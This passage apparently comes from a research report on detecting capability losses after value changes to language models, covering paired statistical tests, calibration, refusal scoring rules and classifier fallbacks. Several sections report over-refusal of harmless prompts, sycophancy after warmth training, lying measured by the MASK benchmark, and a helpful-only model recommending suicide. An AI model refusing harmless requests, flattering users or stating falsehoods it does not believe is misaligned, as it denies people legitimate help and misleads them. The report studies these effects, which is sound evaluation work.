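At the usual 5% threshold, the loss is significant in the model with few flips but not in the other. An evaluator with only the two totals couldn't tell these cases apart and would call neither loss significant. A before-and-after comparison that reports only totals therefore has much less power to detect small losses than a paired one, which requires only keeping the individual answers.

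McNemar's test still tests only for a net change. If 702 MMLU answers change from right to wrong and 702 change from wrong to right, the test detects no difference. To show how much the model has changed, an evaluator also has to report the number of flips.

### No significant drop, or no drop

Developers often report that a value change caused "no significant drop" in an ability. This means only that the evaluator didn't detect a drop, though readers take it to mean that the ability survived. With a small enough test, an evaluator will almost never detect a drop. The capability check that Chen and colleagues applied to their automated researchers' methods has this weakness, since more of the methods would have passed if the test had been smaller.

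To show that a score has not dropped by a meaningful amount, the evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a change would matter, and then show that the real change is smaller. A common method is an equivalence test called TOST (two one-sided tests). With a limit of 5 points, one test has to rule out a loss of 5 or more and the other a gain of 5 or more. Both succeed if the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5. A benchmark with few questions gives a wide interval, which makes it harder for the developer to show that there was no meaningful drop.

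In the earlier case, 5 percent of the answers flip each way and the totals match. On MMLU, the paired 90 percent interval then extends about 0.4 points either side of zero, which is good evidence against a net loss of one point. On GPQA Diamond, with ten flips each way, it extends 3.7 points, which would satisfy a 5-point limit on the loss but not a 3-point limit.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, made an equivalence test with a 5-point limit the main measure of a preference-training experiment, and fixed the analysis before most of the training runs. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. The training data held 647 pairs of responses about company filings. In some pairs the preferred response called the right software tool and the rejected one a wrong tool, and in the rest the preferred response was a long analysis and the rejected one a shorter version stripped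 of figures and dates. This is at the edge of what counts as a value change, since it mostly alters the style the model favours. Yuan repeated the training eight times with different random seeds and tested each result on three tasks of 160 questions. In all of them the model had to write its answer:

| Task | Before | After, average of eight runs | Change | 90% interval across runs | 90% interval across questions |
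|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a company's ticker, a section and a date from a text | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 |
| Writing a call to a software tool | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Assigning a query to one of five categories | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Extraction passed the equivalence test. Tool calls failed it narrowly, because one interval extends just past 5 points, and sorting queries into categories failed by a wide margin. An evaluator who had run only the extraction task could have shown, by a stricter standard than most published work meets, that the training did no harm, and this would have been correct but only for that task.

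Counting individual answers reveals changes that the averages hide. Over the eight runs, extraction gained 15 correct answers and lost 22, so the gains offset most of the losses. Tool calls gained none and lost 45. The original model had failed only 2 of the 160 tool-call questions, which left almost no room for gains to offset losses. This is at least one advantage of tests on which the original model is nearly perfect.

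Final scores on the category task also varied between training runs, from 48.75 to 76.88, although only the random seed differed. Most published comparisons rest on a single run. Here, McNemar's test on any one run would have confirmed a loss without showing how much the scores varied.

The category task also shows that a large loss on written answers can have causes other than format. The task is close to a multiple-choice question, except that the model has to write the label. By the end of training, 10.6 percent of its replies were not valid labels, and many of the bad replies at an earlier stage were invented labels in the right style. Likelihood scoring over the five valid labels would have ignored these inventions. But even if every invalid final reply had counted as right, the score would have been about 74, still almost 20 points below where it started. In most of its errors, the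 model chose a valid label that was wrong.

Generative scoring can also mislead, and it nearly produced a false result here. Partway through training, the extraction score was 61.6 percent under strict matching. The model had begun to write section names differently from the answer key, such as "1" where the key had "Item 1". Once Yuan accepted both forms, the score was 98.8 percent.

### One training run, several costs

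Yuan's tasks all required written answers. Kim and colleagues used both kinds of scoring. They graded MMLU and the science exam ARC-Challenge by likelihood, and had the models write answers for IFEval, the programming test HumanEval and GSM8K. Their training data came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness, each containing more than 42,000 training pairs.

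After training on the helpfulness part, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 68.78 to 66.22 on MMLU, from 80.55 to 70.68 on IFEval and from 84.91 to 76.27 on GSM8K. Anyone who read the cost off MMLU would have put it at under 3 points, and anyone who read it off IFEval at almost 10. The losses in points for all four combinations of model and data were:

| Test | Scoring | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
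|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | likelihood | 2.56 | 3.12 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| ARC-Challenge | likelihood | 2.05 | 3.76 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| IFEval | written | 9.87 | 6.43 | 5.99 | 2.84 |
| HumanEval | written | 3.66 | 5.48 | 4.88 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K | written | 8.64 | 8.34 | 0.23 | 3.34 |

The losses average 1.7 points on the tests scored by likelihood and 5.0 on those where the model writes an answer. Kim and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some of the smaller losses could be sampling error. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a loss of 3.66 points is six problems. But the Llama model's losses on MMLU and GSM8K are several times larger than sampling error would explain.

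The clearest cases come from experiments in which Kim and colleagues were looking for preference data that does less damage. They trained the Llama model on various selections of 5 percent of the helpfulness pairs, about 2,200 pairs each. The model trained on the pairs that were easiest to learn lost 0.80 points on MMLU and 0.34 on ARC-Challenge, which is small enough that most developers would report no loss, but it also lost 5.61 points on GSM8K and 12.45 on IFEval. A model trained on a different selection lost 0.73 points on MMLU and 8.56 on GSM8K, while the one trained on Kim and colleagues' own selection lost 0.32 on MMLU and gained 0.69 on GSM8K. These last two models differ by more than nine points on GSM8K but by less than half a point on MMLU, which is well within the error of an unpaired comparison.

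The tests differ in content as well as scoring method, so likelihood scoring may not explain the whole difference in results. MMLU mostly asks for a fact or a short inference. A GSM8K problem takes several steps, and one mistake usually spoils the answer. If a model gets each of five steps right 96.8 percent of the time, it solves 85 percent of the problems, but at 94.7 percent per step it solves only 76 percent. A loss of about 2 points per step thus becomes 9 points per problem, which is close to what happened to the Llama model. IFEval mostly tests the form of a response, which preference training might be expected to disturb first. Separating the effects of scoring and content would require scoring the same questions by likelihood and by generated answers, before and after the change. Kim and colleagues didn't do this, so their table supports the narrower conclusion that likelihood-scored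 knowledge tests are a poor guide to the size of losses elsewhere.

Multiple-choice scores can still help rank models roughly by how much capability they lost. Across the twelve versions of the Llama model that Kim and colleagues trained for helpfulness, those that lost more on MMLU also tended to lose more on GSM8K. The correlation is about 0.7, and leaving out the version with the largest MMLU loss hardly changes it. But the losses on GSM8K were on average six times as large, so MMLU often put the models in roughly the right order while making all the differences look negligible. In TamperBench, which tests open-weight models after tampering, scores on several capability tests likewise usually fell together with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

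### When the multiple-choice score does fall

Retraining that targets refusals can noticeably lower a multiple-choice score. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wanted models to refuse dangerous requests more supportively, by acknowledging the person, suggesting a small practical step and pointing to professional help. They wrote 14 example responses, which a psychologist reviewed, and matched them to thousands of prompts in five areas, including violence and drug use. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on 7,019 of these pairs.

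The model's MMLU score fell from 84.43 to 80.20. Each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the drop can't be sampling error. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing how a passage continues, the score rose by 0.3 points, from 63.77 to 64.05 (the paper's text gives the rise as 3 points, but its table doesn't support that). The researchers ran both tests in the LM Evaluation Harness but don't state the scoring method. The harness's standard versions of both tests use likelihood scoring, so the MMLU drop probably doesn't come from refusals. If so, the model's most probable answer letter changed on some questions, more often from right to wrong than the reverse.

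This is good evidence that a value change can move such a score. Kim and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on more than 42,000 varied preference pairs, and it lost half a point on MMLU. Barmina and colleagues used a sixth as many examples, all built on 14 responses, and went over them five times. The narrowness of the data may have lowered the score more than the amount of training did, though the models and training methods differ too much for a firm conclusion.

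The model's HellaSwag score stayed level through the same training, although its behaviour changed a great deal. Its compliance with the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench fell from 17.1 percent to zero. A language model also scored how relevant its replies to sensitive messages were to the person's situation, and the average fell from 3.90 to 3.37 out of 5. Barmina and colleagues read the weak replies and found that the model often gave a generic crisis script, sometimes in response to factual or harmless questions.

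Replacing a one-line prompt with a long system prompt describing the new style of refusal barely moved the unmodified model's MMLU score, from 84.53 to 85.05, but lowered its HellaSwag score from 62.08 to 57.11. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so the five-point drop can't be lost knowledge. A drop in a likelihood score therefore needs checking as much as an unchanged one does.

### What a level score excludes

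If a model scores the same on all of MMLU before and after a value change, it hasn't suffered a broad net loss of more than about a point in the knowledge that MMLU covers. Severe general damage is also unlikely, because scores on different benchmarks tend to fall together.

Kim and colleagues found losses of 5 to 12 points on tasks where the model has to write several correct steps or follow detailed instructions, alongside MMLU losses of under a point. A stable MMLU score therefore doesn't rule out a loss of that size. It also doesn't show that the model would give its answers to a user instead of refusing, or that its answers are the same as before. A stable score on GPQA Diamond rules out even less, because the benchmark has only 198 questions and a loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed even in a paired comparison.

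Developers could settle several of these doubts with data they already have. If they published both models' answers to every question, along with the probability of each option, anyone could count the answers that changed, run a paired test and check whether correct options had become less probable while still ranking first.

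## Changes that the usual tests do not cover

A benchmark can miss a loss because it is too imprecise to detect a small change in the ability it measures. More questions and paired scoring can fix that, but they don't help if the benchmark doesn't measure the affected ability at all. For example, adding a thousand chemistry questions to a test would not reveal whether the model has become too quick to reassure people.

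*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) is typical. It reports that varying the refusals in models' safety-training data made a negligible difference to general performance on six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, including MMLU and GSM8K. None of the six is designed to detect a change in disposition, meaning a stable tendency in how a model responds, such as optimism, caution or stated confidence.

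### Stock calls with and without refusals

"Abliteration" is a common name for removing a model's refusals, supposedly without changing anything else. Fafuła (2026) tested that claim in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* using a task unrelated to refusals, betting on whether a share price will rise or fall over the next week.

Fafuła ran Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each in its original form and in a version without refusals. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read briefs and a debate that other AI agents had written, then chose "up" or "down" and gave a time horizon, a confidence between 0 and 1, the main risks, and a one-sentence "confession" of what spoke against its decision. The four models judged 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in each of 18 weeks, five times per company, for a total of 21,600 calls.

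Fafuła chose the task of predicting weekly share prices because their movements are close to random. If two models read the same evidence and one bets on a rise more often, they differ in inclination, because neither has any skill at the task.

| Measure | Gemma, change without refusals (95% interval) | Qwen, change without refusals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" calls | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
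| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the confession, in words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Calls with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |

The market's rise over the period can't explain the extra optimism, since both versions of each model were tested on the same market data. In weeks when the market fell, the gap was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

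A test of instruction following would have shown almost no difference between the original and modified models. Every response from all four models was in the required format, and the two Qwen versions had identical results on the other format checks. In 85 percent of its responses, the modified Gemma gave a specific price or level that would reverse its call, compared with 95 percent for the original.

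Trading results would have been an even worse guide. In weeks when the index of large companies rose, the modified Gemma's calls on those companies gained 0.57 percent on average, while the original's lost 0.04 percent. In weeks when the index fell, the modified model's calls lost 0.61 percent and the original's gained 0.05 percent. Someone who tested the two models only in a rising market could have concluded that removing refusals had made Gemma a better investor.

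The original models refused none of their 10,800 calls, and Fafuła concludes that the differences are purely side effects of the change, with no suppressed opinion for it to release. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a tendency too weak to make a model refuse could still have made its calls more cautious, and removing refusals might have removed that caution too. Fafuła replies that removing such caution should raise confidence in every model, whereas confidence rose in Qwen and fell in Gemma. But the fall in Gemma was less than a hundredth of the scale.

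The study is a draft by one independent author and covers two model families, one task and one role, all in Polish. The same publisher made both modified versions, so versions made by someone else might behave differently. Fafuła chose some of the measures after seeing the data, and discarded and repeated one run because of a fault in the set-up. The rise in optimism is the best-supported result, and it is large enough to matter to anyone who uses such a model for decisions.

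### Predicting what people do

Betting on share prices has no skill to lose, but predicting people's choices does. For the multi-round games, where base models usually predicted better than post-trained ones, Shapira and colleagues used 10,050 decisions by people who had divided a sum of money, bought from a seller who might be lying, haggled over a price, or played ten rounds of a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each decision, the model read the rules and everything that had happened so far. The researchers then took its probabilities for the next token:

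predicted chance of accepting = P(accept) / sum of the probabilities of all permitted choices

They measured the correlation between these predictions and what people had done. This method is similar to likelihood scoring, but it uses the probability itself instead of only the top-ranked option, so it captures small shifts. They left out pairs in which either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on the permitted choices, and pairs in which neither model predicted well.

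| Decisions | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Haggling over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| Single-round two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The reversal also happened within games. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained models beat the base models 61 to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training on human approval moves a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. That is a decent guide to a one-off choice, but less so after a few rounds, when people retaliate, bluff and respond to how the other side has treated them. In the single-round games, the post-trained models' predictions correlated more closely with the Nash equilibrium, where each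 player's choice is the best reply to the other's (0.41 on average, against 0.28 for base models).

The base models still won by five to one when both models got the same plain prompt, so prompt format doesn't explain the result. The differences were also sizable. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 among models with under 3 billion weights and 0.36 among those with 14 billion or more.

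Most of the people were unknowingly playing against language models, which may have affected their behaviour. The comparison also covers everything developers do after pretraining, so value changes are only part of the cause. Still, these predictions have right answers, and getting more of them wrong is a loss of performance that MMLU does not test for. The models may well still have the knowledge needed to make the predictions. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a model that had simply forgotten things should also have done worse on the single-round games and lotteries.

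### A model trained only to be helpful

A value change can affect behaviour so far from its purpose that few evaluators would look for it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied how OpenAI's models come to behave badly after further training on bad advice. One of the models they started with was a version of GPT-4o trained only to be helpful. OpenAI had left refusals and safety-related requests out of the model's training data and rewarded it for answering everything.

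The researchers gave the model 44 prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money, and counted responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Before the model was given any of the bad advice, 7 percent of its responses met these criteria. About half of those recommended suicide to someone who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were insults or reckless instructions that nobody had requested.

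The researchers believe that the effects of training the model to comply with harmful requests had spread to its responses to harmless ones. The spread was narrow, and with so few prompts, three prompts that went wrong every time would be enough to produce the 7 percent. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary human-written material then raised its score to as much as three times the original level, mostly through more responses of the same kinds. An evaluator who tested only the finished model might have blamed the human-written material.

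### Confidence and variety

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent. To measure this, evaluators sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Zero is perfect. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven base models with their developers' post-trained versions on MMLU-Pro:

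| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

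Some accuracy scores rose and others fell, and the average change was almost zero. But calibration error grew at least fivefold in every model. If the largest Gemma model is overconfident throughout, its error of 0.48 means its average confidence is about 96 percent, although it gets fewer than half the questions right. Accuracy scores don't show this because they don't measure confidence.

Some of this damage comes from the training method rather than the new values. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small Qwen model in different ways on the same data, mostly questions with known answers. Fine-tuning on the right answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made calibration worse, even without moral or political content. Two developers who give a model the same values by different methods might therefore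 get very different calibration.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a proposed mechanism called preference collapse, in which a model learning which answer people prefer shifts probability to that answer from others that could also be correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers let calibration decline because they don't usually measure it. Sceptics of stable benchmark scores worry about this selection effect.

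At least some of the loss is reversible. Hu and colleagues blended the weights of a base model with those of its post-trained version, without any new training. One blend of Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0 percent on GPQA, compared with 31.5 for the base model and 29.1 for the post-trained model, and its calibration error was 0.065 instead of 0.320. Blends closer to the base model produced more toxic text, so the repair partly undoes the value change. Post-training can also improve predictions about people. On SimBench, a test of simulating human behaviour, post-training raised the score from 7.7 to 18.2, and the best blend reached 20.4.

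Post-training also often reduces the variety of a model's output, which may raise its score on a standard benchmark. Suppose one model solves each of 100 problems on half its attempts, while another always solves the same 60 and never the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model scores higher, 60 to about 50. With ten attempts, the first would solve nearly all 100 problems and the second still only 60, which matters to anyone who can check the answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning raised success on the first attempt but lowered it over many.

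Fiction depends on variety even more, but *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that studies of alignment's side effects rarely examine creative writing. It cites one study that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data.

Some evidence points the other way. Much of a base model's variety consists of bad answers, and the work on diversity collapse also cites a finding that preference-trained models are more varied than base models when only high-quality outputs count. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that base models, given certain prompts, converge on the same favoured answers. On that account, post-training reveals and strengthens a sameness that was already there. A novelist may lose just as much in practice, but a developer can't assume that undoing the value change would restore the variety.

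### When a changed disposition is a lost capability

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a way to tell a capability from what they call a propensity, which is close to what this section calls a disposition. More of a capability never hurts. With θ for the model's ability, *b* for the difficulty of the task and *a* for how sharply success depends on the gap between them, a standard formula is:

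P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

This rises steadily with θ. A propensity can fail by excess as well as by lack, so they multiply two such curves, one for a lower limit and one for an upper:

P(success) ∝ σ(*a*(θ − lower)) × σ(*a*(upper − θ))

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues scale the product so that the chance of success is 100 percent midway between the limits and about 50 percent at each limit. In one of their examples, a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, or a 1 percent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the 1 percent chance and a timid one takes the certain $10, so both fail, though not for lack of arithmetic. In experiments on six model families, the researchers predicted success better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity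 Measurement* (2026) extends their method to more traits and notes that the EU's code of practice for AI also suggests considering propensities.

By this test, calibration is a capability, since nobody is better off with a model that is 96 percent confident and right half the time. Variety is a disposition, because brainstorming needs a lot of it and a question about a tax deadline needs none. The optimism in Fafuła's models is also a disposition. It isn't a value change, because nobody meant to cause it, and it didn't destroy any skill on an unpredictable task. It becomes a problem when someone uses the model for work that calls for less optimism, such as reviewing a fund's risks. Listing it under "no loss of capability" would be correct but would leave that person badly informed.

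TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, is harder to classify. A model may score lower because it no longer knows that coughing can't stop a heart attack. It may instead know this but tell the user something more agreeable, or it may answer where it used to hold back. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that tests of this type mostly measure accuracy, though developers often present them as tests of honesty. They note that TruthfulQA scores at first fell as models got larger, because the larger models repeated misconceptions more often, and then rose with still larger models.

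The MASK benchmark measures honesty separately from accuracy. An evaluator first asks a model for a statement in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as writing a press release. The evaluator then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. A false belief counts as inaccuracy, and a statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). An evaluator could run the same procedure before and after a value change. If the neutral answers stayed correct and only the statements became less truthful, the model would have kept its knowledge.

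The best evidence on TruthfulQA itself comes from training models to be warmer, which mainly changes their style but also changes what they favour when kindness and accuracy conflict. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on real conversations whose responses they had rewritten to be warmer while keeping the content. Errors rose by 8.4 points on TruthfulQA, 8.6 on medical questions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

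Much of this drop looks like a change in disposition. The gap between warm and original models averaged 7.4 points on plain questions and 11.9 when the user mentioned being sad, and a user's mood can't alter what a model knows. Ibrahim and colleagues also used a system prompt to tell three unmodified models to be warm, and saw similar but weaker and less consistent effects. The extra errors on plain trivia questions could still partly reflect lost knowledge. Either way, users get more wrong answers, so any account of what the change made worse should include the drop, preferably reported separately instead of averaged with MMLU.

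### Finding a cost by running enough tests

Anyone who thinks the capability loss is small can fairly reply that, with enough tests, every change will look harmful on at least one. If a value change has no effect and an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

Researchers should name their tests in advance and repeat them on other models. Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the main data. The predicted rise in optimism appeared in both model families. The predicted drop in very low confidence ratings could hardly be tested, because no model gave such ratings more than 0.2 percent of the time. At a higher cut-off, which Fafuła chose afterwards, Gemma's low ratings rose from 16 to 30 percent of calls instead of falling. The third prediction concerned words of doubt, but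 Fafuła chose the word list only after the run, so that result is exploratory.

If removing refusals had no effect on optimism, the chance of a significant rise in both model families would be about 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. The true chance is higher, because both families judged the same companies in the same weeks and had the same modifier. Fafuła also planned the study in two stages. The share of "up" calls rose on 20 large companies (by 14.3 points for Gemma and 5.7 for Qwen) and again on 40 mid-sized ones (by 11.1 and 8.2).

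Even a repeated result could come from retraining of any kind. To check this, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models on the same conversations, with the responses rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and the test, so fine-tuning as such wasn't the cause.

Anyone who specifies a test in advance should also specify how large a change would matter, and to whom. For example, Gemma's average confidence fell by 0.008, a statistically significant change that hardly any user would notice.

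## How refusals raise some scores and lower others

When a model refuses a test question, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have answered, and benchmarks differ in how they score refusals. A value change that makes a model refuse more can therefore raise one score and lower another without changing its ability.

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. After a value change it refuses 20 of them, 6 of which it would have got right, and answers the other 80 exactly as before. It now has 54 right answers, 26 wrong ones and 20 refusals. The capability cost is zero, because the model would still get 60 right if it answered everything. Its score depends on the rule for refusals:

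| What happens to a refusal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as wrong | 60 | 54 |
| Left out (answered-only accuracy) | 60 | 67.5 |
| Counts as right | 60 | 74 |
| Scores zero, while each wrong answer loses a point | +20 | +28 |
| Goes to a second model, which gets 5 of the 20 right | 60 | 59 |
| Goes to a better second model, which gets 10 of the 20 right | 60 | 64 |

Evaluators who mark by exact match count refusals as wrong, even if they never decided to, because "I can't help with that" doesn't match the answer key. Leaving refusals out turns the same behaviour into a gain of 7.5 points, because the refused questions in this example were hard for this model. Refusing easy questions would have lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered.

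The fourth rule resembles exams that take marks off for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Let *q* be the model's chance of getting a question right and *p* the penalty for getting it wrong. Refusing scores zero, while answering scores on average:

gain from answering = *q* − *p* × (1 − *q*)

Refusing is the better choice when the expected score from answering is negative, which happens when *q* is below *p* / (1 + *p*). This threshold is 50 percent when an error loses a full point and 20 percent when it loses a quarter of a point. The model in the example would have got 30 percent of the refused questions right, which is between the two thresholds. Its refusals therefore raise its score by 8 points under the full penalty but lower it from 50 to 47.5 under the quarter-point penalty.

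The last two rules use a fallback, so the result depends on the second model. If that model is good enough at the refused questions, the changed model appears to improve by refusing them.

These effects reverse when a value change removes refusals. If the refusing model were the original and the changed model answered everything, accuracy would rise by 6 points and the score with a full penalty would fall by 8, even though the model's knowledge had not changed. A developer could advertise the higher accuracy as a gain in intelligence, and a critic could present the lower penalized score as a loss of reliability.

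### Tests on which refusals help

When a model writes its own answers to TruthfulQA, an answer counts as truthful if it makes no false claim. A model that answered "I have no comment" to all 817 questions would therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness, but zero on the benchmark's separate score for informativeness. When Ouyang and colleagues told their preference-trained model to give that answer unless it was completely certain, it scored far higher for truthfulness alone than for truthfulness and informativeness together. A developer who publishes only the truthfulness score after changing a model's values may be reporting little more than an increase in refusals.

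BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. In one item, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a ride by phone, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable using the phone. It can choose the grandfather, the grandson or a version of "unknown". Each item has an ambiguous form, where the text doesn't give the answer and "unknown" is right, and another form, where an extra sentence gives the answer and "unknown" is wrong. A model that always picks "unknown" gets all the ambiguous items right and all the others wrong. A value change that makes a model more cautious can therefore look like less bias on the ambiguous items and worse reading ability on the rest, and the average over both may barely change.

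OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its summary score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one over all the questions and one over the attempted questions only. In the 100-question example both accuracies start at 60, so the summary score is 60. Afterwards they are 54 and 67.5, which gives:

2 × 54 × 67.5 / (54 + 67.5) = 60

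The summary score doesn't change, although the model now refuses a fifth of the test. Refusing a question raises this score if the model's chance of answering it correctly is less than half its current score, and here that chance, 30 percent, happens to be exactly half of 60. The exact match is a coincidence, but it shows how a score designed to balance accuracy against caution can hide a large change in willingness to answer. An evaluator would have to look at the "not attempted" count to find it.

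AA-Omniscience is a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its headline score is right answers minus wrong ones, as in the fourth row of the table. The test also counts toward the company's overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10 percent and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5 percent. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right. In the example, it falls from 100 percent (40 out of 40) to about 57 percent (26 out of 46). The loss of accuracy takes 0.6 points off the index and the lower hallucination rate adds 2.2, so the 20 refusals raise the model's index score by about 1.6 points.

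These rules make sense for a model that declines because it doesn't know the answer. A user is better off with "I don't know" than with an invented date. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* similarly treats the share of declined items as a measure of whether a system can hold back in unfamiliar conditions, to be read alongside its error rate on the items it answers. But a model can also decline a chemistry question because the topic resembles something dangerous, even when it could easily have answered. A marker who sorts responses only into correct, incorrect and not attempted will count both refusals as not attempted, though the second doesn't help anyone who had a harmless reason for asking.

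Models are likely to refuse some harmless questions on ordinary tests. OR-Bench measures such refusals with 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, tairc reports that a comparison of 25 models on OR-Bench found a rank correlation of 0.878 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless but sensitive ones. A developer who trains a model to refuse more should therefore expect it to refuse some harmless questions too. These refusals will probably be more common on GPQA's biology and chemistry questions than on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

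### The same weights with and without refusals

It is usually hard to tell how much of a lower score comes from refusals, because the training that added them may also have damaged the model's knowledge. A June 2026 release came close to a controlled experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, that run on the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and made Fable 5 generally available with extra classifiers, which it describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding.

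The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work on building competing AI systems. Anthropic set them to be cautious, and at launch they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told which model answered. Developers who send requests from their own programs get a refusal unless they turn on this fallback.

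The testing company Vals AI turned it on. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure, which moved Fable 5 from second place on GPQA Diamond to 94th.

| Model and rule | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, tested by Anthropic | 94.1 |
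| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions | 93.18 |
| Fable 5, with refusals counted as failures | 55.56 |

Anthropic and Vals AI tested the models separately, so the small gap between the first two rows may have other causes. The gap of almost 38 points between the last two rows comes entirely from the scoring rule. If a researcher reported that retraining had lowered a model's score on this test from 93 to 56, most readers would assume that the model had lost much of its scientific knowledge.

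The two Fable scores also show roughly how many questions the classifiers blocked. Opus 4.8 supplied the 37.6 points that disappear under the stricter rule, so it must have handled at least 37.6 percent of the questions. It can't have handled more than 44.4 percent, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.6 percent correctly by itself.

The same change of rule barely affected the Vals Index, the company's overall score, which went from 75.14 to 74.92, presumably because few of its tasks touch on the blocked topics. Both results are accurate for their own mix of questions, but someone who looked only at the index would conclude that refusals hardly matter, and someone who saw only GPQA Diamond would think they ruin the model.

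Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5 with the fallback turned on and published the combined scores. Its launch report (2026) recorded a fallback on about 8 percent of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions, whereas Anthropic had found one in fewer than 5 percent of users' sessions. These rates measure different things, since one session can contain many requests. But a test suite with a lot of graduate-level biology will also trigger the classifiers more often than everyday use does, so counting refusals as failures there exaggerates how often a typical user would encounter a refusal.

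On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53 percent, with Opus 4.8 answering 9 percent of the questions as a fallback. Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46 percent on the whole exam. If it did about as well on the questions it took over, it earned around 4 of Fable 5's 53 points. Under the strictest rule, which counts those questions as wrong, Fable 5 would still lead, but by less than half its original margin of more than 7 points.

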